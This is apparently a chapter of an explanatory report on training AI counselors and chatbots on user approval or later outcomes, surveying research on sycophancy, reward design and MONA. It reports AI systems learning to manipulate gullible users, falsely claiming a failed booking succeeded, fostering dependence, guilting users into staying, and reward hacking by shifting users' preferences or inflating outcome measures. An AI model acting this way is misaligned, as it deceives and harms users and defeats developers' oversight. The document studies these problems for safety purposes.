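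Trials with comparison groups have found that some treatments people liked did not help them, or may even have harmed them. In psychological debriefing, for example, a counselor meets with survivors soon after a traumatic event and has them go over what happened and how they felt. Richard McNally, Richard Bryant and Anke Ehlers concluded in *Does Early Psychological Intervention Promote Recovery from Posttraumatic Stress?* (2003) that most survivors call debriefing helpful, but there is no convincing evidence that it prevents post-traumatic stress disorder. Some controlled studies suggested that it slows natural recovery.

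In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in 1939, counselors in Massachusetts visited and supported boys for about five years on average, while similar boys, chosen at random, got no such help. Joan McCord traced the men decades later for *A Thirty-Year Follow-Up of Treatment Effects* (1978). Two-thirds of the treated men who answered said that the program had helped them. Yet on several measures, including signs of alcoholism and early death, the treated group had done worse than the comparison group. Even a rating collected thirty years later would have made the program look successful, because the men could not know how they would have fared without it.

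Ratings might be more useful for catching harm that clients do notice. Stiles and colleagues found that clients seldom marked items about a session hindering them, but suggested that these items could flag problem sessions. *Session Reactions Scale 3* (2023) can score helpful and hindering reactions separately. A developer could send reports of hindering reactions to a human reviewer, because a rare complaint would have little effect if it were averaged into a reward.

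### A reward for lifting the client's mood

Some AI counselors now train on a client's changing emotions, with a language model playing the client. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that simulated clients tend to give in after a few turns, so a counselor model can look effective just by being smooth and superficially empathetic. They built a simulated client that resists when the counselor's behavior confirms its negative expectations. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 still got high marks from an automatic judge when counseling this client. The researchers attribute this to the models avoiding the client's resistance.

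Their own counselor has one model that chooses a strategy, such as reassurance or confrontation, and another that writes the reply. They trained the first model with reinforcement learning. The simulated client has an emotion score from 0 to 100, with high values representing positive emotion and engagement. The counselor gains up to 1 point when the score rises, in proportion to the rise, and loses up to 1 point when it falls. Moving to the next stage of the session adds 0.5 points, or 2.5 if the client's emotion score is above 70. Straying from the current stage subtracts 0.1 points per step.

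Suppose the simulated client is the man who fears elevators, his emotion score is 74, and the counselor is about to set homework. The counselor can ask him to ride an elevator once this week, or suggest a breathing exercise and leave elevators for later. For this example, assume that a 10-point change in emotion is worth the full point, and that the counselor gets the larger stage reward only if the emotion score is still above 70 after the client reacts.

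| Homework | Client's emotion | Emotion reward | Stage reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride an elevator | 74 → 66 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Breathing exercise | 74 → 78 | +0.4 | +2.5 | +2.9 |

The breathing exercise wins by 3.2 points, mostly because of the threshold at 70. If the threshold applied to the client's emotion before the reaction, both options would earn the 2.5 points, and the breathing exercise would still win, but by 1.2.

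That is only one turn. The training adds up rewards over a conversation of up to 35 turns, with no discount on later ones, so it is not myopic. If the man's score climbs from 66 to 78 over the next few turns, the counselor earns back 1.2 points, and the emotion rewards for the two kinds of homework come out equal. In general, as long as no single change is large enough to hit the limit, the emotion rewards add up to the client's final emotion minus the starting emotion, so a dip doesn't lower the total if the client recovers before the session ends. The counselor could also keep the stage bonus by first raising the man's mood well above 70 and then bringing up the elevator, which might even be good practice.

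The reward fails when recovery takes longer than the session. If the man leaves at 66, nervous about the week ahead, the counselor permanently loses 0.8 points, and gains nothing if he rides the elevator on Thursday and finds that he can breathe. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures progress within a session and may not carry over to long-term goals.

The trained system still confronted clients, perhaps because a well-judged challenge can raise the simulated client's emotion. The stage rewards also push it to keep the session moving. Four licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioral therapy rated the effectiveness of its strategies at 4.23 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for the version without reinforcement learning. They judged transcripts, as experts do when they score a therapist's individual moves. The clients were simulated, so the ratings could not measure whether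 anyone got better or worse in the following week.

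## What do assistants trained on immediate approval do to people over time?

A counselor that puts off the elevator ride to keep its client comfortable slows his progress. Immediate approval can also reward a counselor for doing harm. If a client says he is tempted to start drinking again and hopes to hear that it's fine, the counselor can earn a high rating by telling him it is. A short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the rating comes right after the reply.

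### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from this kind of feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had language models play its users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the model on the conversations that the simulated users had rated especially well or badly, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

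In the therapy setting, a simulated user describes an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the chatbot replies once. At first, every user approved of replies that supported the urge. Within a few rounds, the chatbot stopped discussing the consequences and began encouraging users to act on their urges, sometimes with advice on how to do so.

Williams and colleagues point out that many real clients would prefer a hard truth, so they also tried a mixed population. Some users approved of encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The others approved of good advice and came across as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the gullible group, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while behaving normally with everyone else.

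Some invented ratings show why being rare doesn't protect these users. Suppose sensible advice gets a 5 from everyone, while encouragement gets a 9 from the gullible 2 percent and a 1 from the rest. Encouraging everyone would average only 1.16, but encouraging just the gullible users and advising the rest would average 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.08, slightly more than the 5 for advising everyone. If the group were smaller, the gain would shrink but stay positive, as long as the model could recognize its members. A model might never discover a strategy that works on very few people, but 2 percent was enough in this experiment.

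A developer who read 50 random conversations with such a chatbot would find, on average, one with a gullible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't help much either, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model. Mixing safety examples into training improved the models' scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior. Using a second model to filter out problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

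Two other settings would benefit from opposite changes to the training horizon. In one, a chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. Users can't see the error and dislike hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A longer horizon that included the ruined trip would have penalized the lie. In the other setting, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Myopic training, which uses a shorter horizon, would have removed that incentive.

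Williams and colleagues call the smoking setup unrealistic, and they designed the feedback in every setting to be easy to exploit. Their results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it.

### Approval of real chatbots

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with a real product. In April 2025, it withdrew a model update after users complained that the model validated them too much (Vecchione, Ye et al., *Engagement-Optimized Care*, 2026). OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably made the model more agreeable. The update also included other changes, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

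In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could disempower the user. In some, the chatbot agreed that other people were persecuting the user, or passed a definite moral judgment on someone who wasn't there. In others, it wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The potential for disempowerment became more common over time, and users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of it. They may have liked the agreement, or been grateful to hand over a decision they wanted someone else to make. Either way, training on these ratings would presumably favor such conversations,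 but the study did not compare training methods.

### Agreement during a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's readers. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

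They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how endorsement changed their answers compared with criticism, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

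| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Endorsement affected people's judgment less in real conflicts than in imagined ones, but it still made them more certain and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the chatbot more. In the imagined conflicts, the effect on judgment was about the same whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

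The experiments compared agreement with criticism, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Some of the difference may come from criticism making participants more contrite. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been right to think they had done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, so the "dependence" in the title refers to trust and willingness to return after a single conversation.

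### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral comparison and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to no AI or to one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which agreed with users, stayed neutral or challenged them. Participants had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

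At the start of the project, the researchers found that people look mainly to friends and family, not to AI, for understanding and validation. The agreeable version provided both, and its users came closer to treating the AI and the people close to them as equally good sources of advice. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

Users of the agreeable version were also less satisfied with their social interactions, scoring 5.51 points compared with 5.70. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations would move an average person down to about the 42nd percentile on a bell curve. Ibrahim and colleagues planned this as an exploratory measure, so it needs confirmation. They found no difference in time spent with other people, intellectual humility or emotional well-being.

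Throughout the three weeks, participants found the agreeable version more helpful than the other two and felt better after using it. A developer who added up the ratings from all 12 sessions would therefore have chosen the same version as one who looked only at the first session, so a longer horizon would not have corrected the ratings in this case.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, for three turns each, and chose one to continue with. The agreeable version was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

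### Advice that people follow

Chatbots also influence people by giving ordinary advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal topic (health, work or relationships) or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal topic said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. Even among people who had called their problem very severe, 62 percent said they had followed the advice.

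Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal topic felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and both groups' well-being was roughly back to where it started. A reward based on mood at the end of the conversation would have favored talking about hobbies. People in this study would have lost little as a result, since the advice on personal topics brought no lasting gain in well-being.

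Whether people follow advice is also a poor measure of whether the advice is good. Those who followed it reported better well-being than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something tend to act on advice and would have felt better anyway.

More influence didn't always mean worse outcomes, though. When the chatbot had personal information about users, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly better than after impersonal advice. The trial covered a single conversation, and a second model screened out harmful replies, so it can't show what happens to people who regularly confide in an ordinary chatbot.

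### From behavior to training

Ibrahim and colleagues created their three versions with instructions rather than further training, so their trial shows how agreement affects people, but not how a model becomes agreeable. Cheng and colleagues think that training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing, but they didn't test this. Williams and colleagues did train models on approval, but they used simulated users, so they couldn't measure whether people's lives got better or worse afterwards.

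Together, the studies make it plausible that training on immediate approval harms some people. However, none of them compared the effects on users of models trained over short and long horizons, so they can't show how much of the agreeableness comes from the short horizon or whether a longer one would reduce it.

Denton and colleagues nonetheless see reliance on short-term evidence as a central weakness of current training. Training on ratings and comparisons rests on the assumption that what people prefer in the moment will also be good for them later. Some developers instead train models to follow written principles, which reduces the reliance on ratings, but Denton and colleagues say these developers still usually judge replies in isolation. Their argument draws on experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues, among others. They don't blame training for every long-term effect of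 AI, and they acknowledge that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to one model's behavior and that overriding what people want for the sake of their well-being may be paternalistic.

### How "long-term value" became retention

Denton and colleagues warn that developers of recommender systems have already tried to optimize for longer-term outcomes, with disappointing results. Developers first designed these systems to get clicks, views and likes. When companies realized that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, they turned to what they called long-term value. But they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the product, and an addictive system can score well on that measure.

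Retention would also mislead a chatbot developer. In the experiment with real conflicts, the chatbot's endorsement made people more willing to return to it and less willing to make up with the other person. In the three-week trial, people became more inclined to ask the agreeable chatbot for advice and less satisfied with their social interactions. A reward based on retention would rise with people's interest in the chatbot but would not measure the effect on their relationships.

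Retention may not even show how helpful users find a product. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 395 users of Ash, a chatbot designed for emotional support. People who mentioned the cost of therapy as a barrier used Ash for 70 percent more sessions than others but did not find it significantly more helpful. Those who mentioned shame or stigma rated it 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale but did not use it significantly more.

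Continued use can also reflect a lack of alternatives. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them over six months. Participants worried about becoming dependent and about hearing only their own side of things, but many kept using the chatbots because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends.

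### Users who want to be challenged, and users helped by validation

In the choice experiment, 45.4 percent of participants picked the neutral or the challenging version over the agreeable one, so a developer who gave everyone the agreeable version would disappoint almost half of them. Letting users pick a style, or offering an opt-in well-being mode, would suit these people better, but it wouldn't help those who choose agreement when it is bad for them.

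For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for discussions of sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. By a rough keyword count, 8 percent of the discussions were about custom instructions that make the chatbot less agreeable. One user who had told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning reported that it now pushed back gently. Of the 42 people who criticized Ash in the survey, eight said it didn't challenge them or offer new perspectives, and five found it too positive or affirming. If people like these rate replies honestly, training an assistant on their immediate approval can reward it for disagreeing.

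Others say that validation helped them. Some Reddit users credited ChatGPT's support with helping them recognize abuse, get through a mental health crisis or criticize themselves less. Vecchione's participants valued being able to talk without feeling judged and at hours when no therapist was available. Of 258 Ash users who compared it with their earlier therapy, 67 percent rated Ash as more helpful. Two of the four researchers behind that survey work for the company that makes Ash, and people who had given up on the chatbot were probably less likely to respond. As with therapy clients, how helpful all these people found the support may also differ from how much it helped them.

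Still, validation can be different from sycophancy. One Reddit user compared ChatGPT's manner to "unconditional positive regard," the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without conditions. A therapist can accept a client this way and still object to his plan to start drinking again. Cheng and Ibrahim tested agreement with people's actions and opinions, so their results aren't evidence against this kind of acceptance. But a user's thumbs-up applies to the whole reply, so when a reply contains both warmth and agreement, training on that thumbs-up reinforces both.

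## What goes wrong when the long-term outcome is the reward?

Immediate ratings can reward a tutor for handing over answers and a counselor for avoiding hard conversations. The obvious remedy is for the developer to contact people a few weeks later, ask how they are doing, and use the answer as the reward. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues for something similar. It proposes that AI companies offer an opt-in mode whose training and evaluation focus on later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress toward the user's goals.

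A later score gives a system credit for help that takes time to work, but also for any other effect it had on the person in the meantime. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to change her diet. Alice would keep eating badly but feel satisfied, and she would sincerely give the assistant a high score if the developer asked her months later.

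The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies which found that training models on whether they convinced the user can make them more persuasive.

### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. The reward function is like the scoring rules of a game, which players can't change by playing.

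Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward function is fixed. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate things. Each θ has its own reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′). A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s, with state of mind θ, leads to the new state s′ and the new state of mind θ′. Because θ′ depends on a, the system can change how the person will judge its actions.

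A single therapy session can therefore have several scores, one for each state of mind the client might be in. If one way of running the session is best by every score, the developer can choose it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and the developer has to decide which score to use.

A reward function that treats the person's state of mind as part of the world doesn't avoid this decision, because it still has to give each action a single number. The natural choice is to use the person's opinion at the time, which gives that opinion priority over what they thought before or will think later.

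### The conspiracy example, step by step

In this model, Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist from the earlier example, has two states of mind, natural and converted. If the system pushes him toward conspiracy theories in one step, he is converted in the next. If it doesn't, he returns to his natural state. While converted, he welcomes pushes and gives −100 to a step when the system does nothing. The table shows what happens if each step gets the score Bob would give it at the time.

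| Step | Bob's state when the system pushes | Score for pushing | Total for pushing | Total for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | Converted | +100 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | Converted | +100 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | Converted | +100 | 200 | 40 |

Pushing is worthwhile in total reward from the third step on, but natural Bob would give those three pushes −300 in total and converted Bob would give them +300. The total of 100 combines natural Bob's score for one step with converted Bob's scores for two, and converted Bob's share of the scores grows with every further step.

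Even if Bob objected more strongly and gave the first push −1,000, from the thirteenth step onward the total reward for pushing would still be higher than for not pushing. He could make his objection grow with the horizon, but Carroll and colleagues point out that converted Bob could then exaggerate in the other direction, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

The same reasoning lies behind their theorem that, over a long enough horizon, changing a person becomes optimal if scores can average higher afterwards than they could without the change. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, actions whose results are certain, and a person who can't change back. Bob can change back, so strictly the theorem covers only a version of him who stays converted. The loss in score from changing the person happens once, but the higher average adds to the total at every later step,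 so even a huge loss only postpones the point at which the change raises the total score.

### Whose judgment should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment they use. One of their examples is a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking. Suppose he believes that only constant self-criticism keeps him from failing. The chatbot has four options, and to keep things simple, it sticks to one of them for four sessions:

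- It can agree with Charlie, who then stays self-critical.
- It can challenge the belief, which makes him more self-accepting from the second session on.
- It can reassure him so constantly that from the second session on he depends on it and cares only about how soothing the next chat is.
- It can do nothing, in which case he starts to doubt the belief by himself after two sessions and becomes self-accepting.

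Each version of Charlie would rate a session differently. These ratings, out of 10, are invented.

| Version of Charlie | Agree | Challenge | Reassure | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critical | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Self-accepting | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Dependent | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The next table adds up the ratings over four sessions under each objective, except for the myopic one, which counts only the current session.

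| Objective | Whose ratings count | Agree | Challenge | Reassure | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Charlie as he was at the start | 32 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Myopic | Charlie as he is now | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Real-time | Charlie as he is in each session | 32 | 26 | 33 | 16 |
| Final | Charlie as he is at the end | 32 | 32 | 40 | 16 |
| Natural-shift | Charlie as he would have been without the chatbot | 18 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
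| Constrained | Same as real-time, but the chatbot may not alter how he develops | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | 16 |
| Privileged | A version the developer chooses, here the self-accepting one | 4 | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version he could become | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The initial and myopic objectives both favor agreeing, which entrenches the harmful belief. Without the chatbot, Charlie would have started to doubt it by the third session. Asking him again later and retraining on his answers wouldn't necessarily help, because after hearing nothing but agreement, he may still ask for more. But the initial objective can also change people. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system that served this ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him writing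 after he had come to hate it.

The real-time and final objectives favor reassurance, which changes Charlie's standards instead of helping him meet them. Under the real-time objective, this result depends on the length of treatment. Agreeing would win by 24 to 23 over three sessions, but the fourth session gives dependent Charlie enough weight for reassurance to win.

Agreeing and challenging both score 32 under the final objective, because each produces a Charlie who approves of what the chatbot did. Reassurance scores higher because it produces a Charlie who approves even more. A satisfaction survey after treatment works like this objective, since the treatment has already changed the person who answers. Carroll and colleagues consider the final objective even more permissive than the real-time one, because it ignores the judgments of earlier versions of the person. In Bob's case, it favors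 conversion even with a horizon of one step. They also think that ordinary training on human feedback resembles the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, measured how far such judgments can diverge by training recommenders on simulated users. An ordinary recommender scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users had when they saw the recommendations, but −0.08 when judged by their initial preferences. A recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 and 6.21, respectively. A developer who looked only at users' current opinions would have picked the ordinary recommender.

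The natural-shift objective scores challenging Charlie only two points higher than agreeing with him, and only because he would soon have doubted the belief anyway. If his doubts had come one session later, agreeing would have scored 25 and challenging 14, so the clients least likely to recover by themselves would get the least help.

The constrained objective rules out any change to the course Charlie would have taken without the chatbot, including a faster recovery, so the chatbot's only option in this example is to do nothing.

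The privileged objective gives the best result here because the developer chose the self-accepting Charlie as the judge. Few therapists would object to that choice. Choosing between the Charlie who stays in his marriage and the one who leaves would be much harder, and a developer who chose wrongly would train the chatbot to push Charlie toward a decision he may have good reason to reject.

Carroll and colleagues themselves propose a test called unambiguous desirability. A plan passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If several plans pass, the test excludes any plan when at least one version prefers another passing plan and no version rates that other plan lower. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks either career is better than staying stuck,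 so encouraging either one passes. Helping Charlie sleep would probably pass too.

Challenging Charlie's belief fails the test because self-critical Charlie gives it 8 points over four sessions, compared with 16 for doing nothing. Dependent Charlie also prefers doing nothing, by 8 to 4. Dependent Charlie would exist only if the chatbot manipulated him, yet his objection alone would be enough to block the treatment. The test also requires a clear definition of doing nothing, which isn't obvious once a client has opened the app and typed a message.

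Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this test would often lead to inaction in practice. They regard influence as unavoidable and propose limiting it. In their model, the system tries to improve a person's estimated well-being but may use only policies that meet several conditions. One condition, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person may later regret the whole course of events.

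This condition alone wouldn't protect Charlie, because the dependent version of him has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran's other conditions would have to rule out the reassurance. One of them limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values, so it could help if Charlie still valued the friends he had stopped seeing. Kanwal and Tran present the model as a sketch and leave open how to measure such conflicts.

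### Outcome measures and how to corrupt them

So far, every score has been one of Charlie's opinions. A developer could also choose an outcome that doesn't depend on what Charlie thinks of the chatbot. Measures are generally harder to corrupt when they depend less on attitudes that a conversation can change.

An unaided exam, like the one in the earlier algebra example, does well in this respect. A tutor could still raise the average score by drilling the types of question that usually come up, or by discouraging weak students from taking the exam. A new exam that covers the whole subject and counts absent students would make both harder.

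A clinician who wasn't involved in the treatment can compare the client with many others and notice things the client leaves out, but much of the assessment still depends on what the client says. A chatbot could raise the assessment score by teaching the client to describe a terrible week as "ups and downs," without making the next week any better.

Wearable sensors don't rely on people's opinions, but people can fool them. *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior* mentions a life insurer that gives a 15 percent discount to customers who are active for at least 15 minutes a day, which gives them a reason to fake activity by shaking their phones. StepBet, an app in which people bet money on reaching their step goals, flags suspicious step counts and may request more data, according to *Put your money where your feet are*. Such checks can catch fake steps, but they can't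 detect when real steps are harmful, as they would be if an AI coach raised the count by persuading someone with a sprained ankle to go for a walk.

Self-reported well-being is closer to what the developer wants to improve, and Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. But people's standards can change between one questionnaire and the next. Researchers call this a response shift. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* distinguishes three types. Patients may redefine a concept such as depression, change which parts of it they consider important, or recalibrate, so that the same number stands for a different level. In an example from *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, someone rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10 and, after having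 a kidney stone, rates the same pain at 5.

Good teaching can also cause a response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts that researchers introduced the term in 1979 after a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the course had been beneficial. The researchers suspected that the course had changed participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic. A reward based on the ratings would have penalized the course.

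In depression treatment, recalibration can make patients' depression scores too high or too low. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which recalibration hid some improvement, and patients in psychotherapy recalibrated more than those on medication. A study of 1,025 adults also suggested that recalibration hid improvement, but in a study of 320 adolescents it made depression scores too low. The way patients report depression can also change without therapy. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* found that depressed mood became less important to how patients with diabetes reported depression, both in those who received therapy and, to a lesser degree, in the control group.

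Nobody was trying to cause these shifts. A system trained on the scores would be rewarded for causing whichever shift raises them, for example by convincing a client that everyone feels as bad as they do.

Carroll and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a person in their original state of mind gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, they give 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states, but an AI earns 5 points a step by leaving them alone, and 0 once and then 20 a step by influencing them. The real-time objective therefore favors influence that the person never wants, only because it makes them give higher scores.

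One partial remedy is to ask people after treatment to rate how they were before it, so that both ratings use the same standard. This would help with ordinary shifts in people's standards. But if the chatbot has convinced a client that it saved them, the client may also remember the past as worse than it was.

Continued use is probably the easiest measure to corrupt, because the chatbot can influence it directly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how popular companion apps respond when a user, played by GPT-4o, says goodbye. In 37 percent of 1,200 farewells, the app tried to keep the user there with tactics such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that it had something to show them.

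In experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a reward based on use over several months might penalize some of these tactics, but it wouldn't penalize gentler ways of keeping people. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that, to keep users engaged, therapy and rehabilitation robots may stick to comfortable exercises and avoid harder ones that users need. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that earlier exposure may have shaped what people keep choosing, so their choices don't show what they would have wanted without it.

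### Late, missing and noisy outcomes

A model may learn very little from a long-term outcome, even one that nobody can corrupt. Suppose a chatbot sends a client 30 replies a week for 12 weeks and then receives one score. Training has to work out which of the 360 replies contributed to that score, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. If each reply counts as one step, a discount factor of 0.99 gives the first reply credit for only about 3 percent of the final score, and a factor of 0.9 gives it almost none. Without discounting, every reply gets full credit, including the useless ones.

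The score also reflects many things besides the chatbot. The client may have found a job or started medication. People often look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Suppose the whole course raises well-being by 0.36 standard deviations and every reply contributes equally. A standard trial would need about 120 clients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of the course. Detecting the effect of a single reply would require almost 16 million in each group. Pooling similar replies from many conversations reduces the number of outcomes needed for training, but that number is still far more than most therapy services could collect.

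Some clients will also leave without providing a score. Suppose 60 of 100 clients improve by 10 points and the other 40 don't improve, so the average improvement is 6 points. If 20 of those 40 stop replying and the developer leaves them out, the average rises to 7.5, and training rewards the chatbot for driving away people it failed to help. If the developer instead counts everyone who leaves as a failure, training rewards the chatbot for holding on to clients who no longer need it.

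By the time the long-term outcomes are known, the developer may have replaced the model, so the scores would measure how people responded to an older version.

Anderson and colleagues argue that, because of these difficulties, training tends to rely on whatever feedback is plentiful. They describe a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after several weeks it may keep the user from facing the truth, and rating each reply separately would not reveal this. They suggest comparing whole conversations by how people feel about them later, which is expensive, or training a second model to predict the eventual outcome from a partial conversation.

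Such predictions can provide feedback after every reply. If the developer adds them to the real reward in a specific form called potential-based shaping, they can speed up learning without changing which behavior scores highest. For the same reason, they can't fix a badly chosen outcome. If the best way to raise the final score is to make Charlie dependent, accurate predictions will only help the chatbot learn to do so sooner.

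Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups for evaluation at first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. Comparing two finished versions of a chatbot takes hundreds or thousands of clients instead of millions, and a model that has never trained on the follow-up scores can't have learned to inflate them. This second advantage would fade if the developer kept releasing whichever version scored best, since repeated selection also optimizes for the score.

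## Can an overseer's forecast replace the outcome?

A developer can train a chatbot with non-myopic approval, in which an overseer forecasts right after each reply how much that reply will help. The developer then doesn't have to train on outcomes that arrive late and that the chatbot can corrupt.

Farquhar and colleagues combine this approval with a short training horizon and call the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They had in mind future AI systems whose plans people can't follow, but the method also applies to a tutor.

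### Adding approval to the reward

For each action, MONA training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. In the algebra example, rᴵ can be the student's rating and rᴬ the experienced teacher's score.

| Reply | Student's rating | Teacher's approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the answer | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Ask a question | 5 | 9 | 14 |
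| Persuade | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Asking still scores higher than telling when the developer adds the student's rating to the teacher's score, but the result depends on how the two are weighted. If the developer gave the teacher's score half as much weight, telling would win by 10 to 9.5.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what a system has an incentive to control under this objective. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then apply the test used earlier for the content-selecting algorithm. The system has an incentive to control anything that its action affects and that in turn affects a reward that counts toward the action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a tutor's reply affects what the student understands today, which affects what they understand next week, and so on. All of these affect rewards that count, so the tutor has an incentive to control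 them all.

Under MONA, the tutor has an incentive to control the situation right after its reply, the student's rating of that reply and the teacher's approval of it, but not any later situation or reward. For example, it would gain nothing by winning the teacher's trust in September so that she scores it leniently in November.

The tutor can still affect the student in November under the theorem, as the teacher hopes it will. The theorem assumes that no arrow leads from later events back to the approval. If the teacher waits for the exam before scoring the replies, a chain again runs from reply to exam to reward, and the incentive returns.

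### A model that writes its own tests

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the developer wouldn't want. It is multi-step if at least two steps are necessary. A tutor that wrote its own quizzes could do this by setting easy questions and then teaching only the answers.

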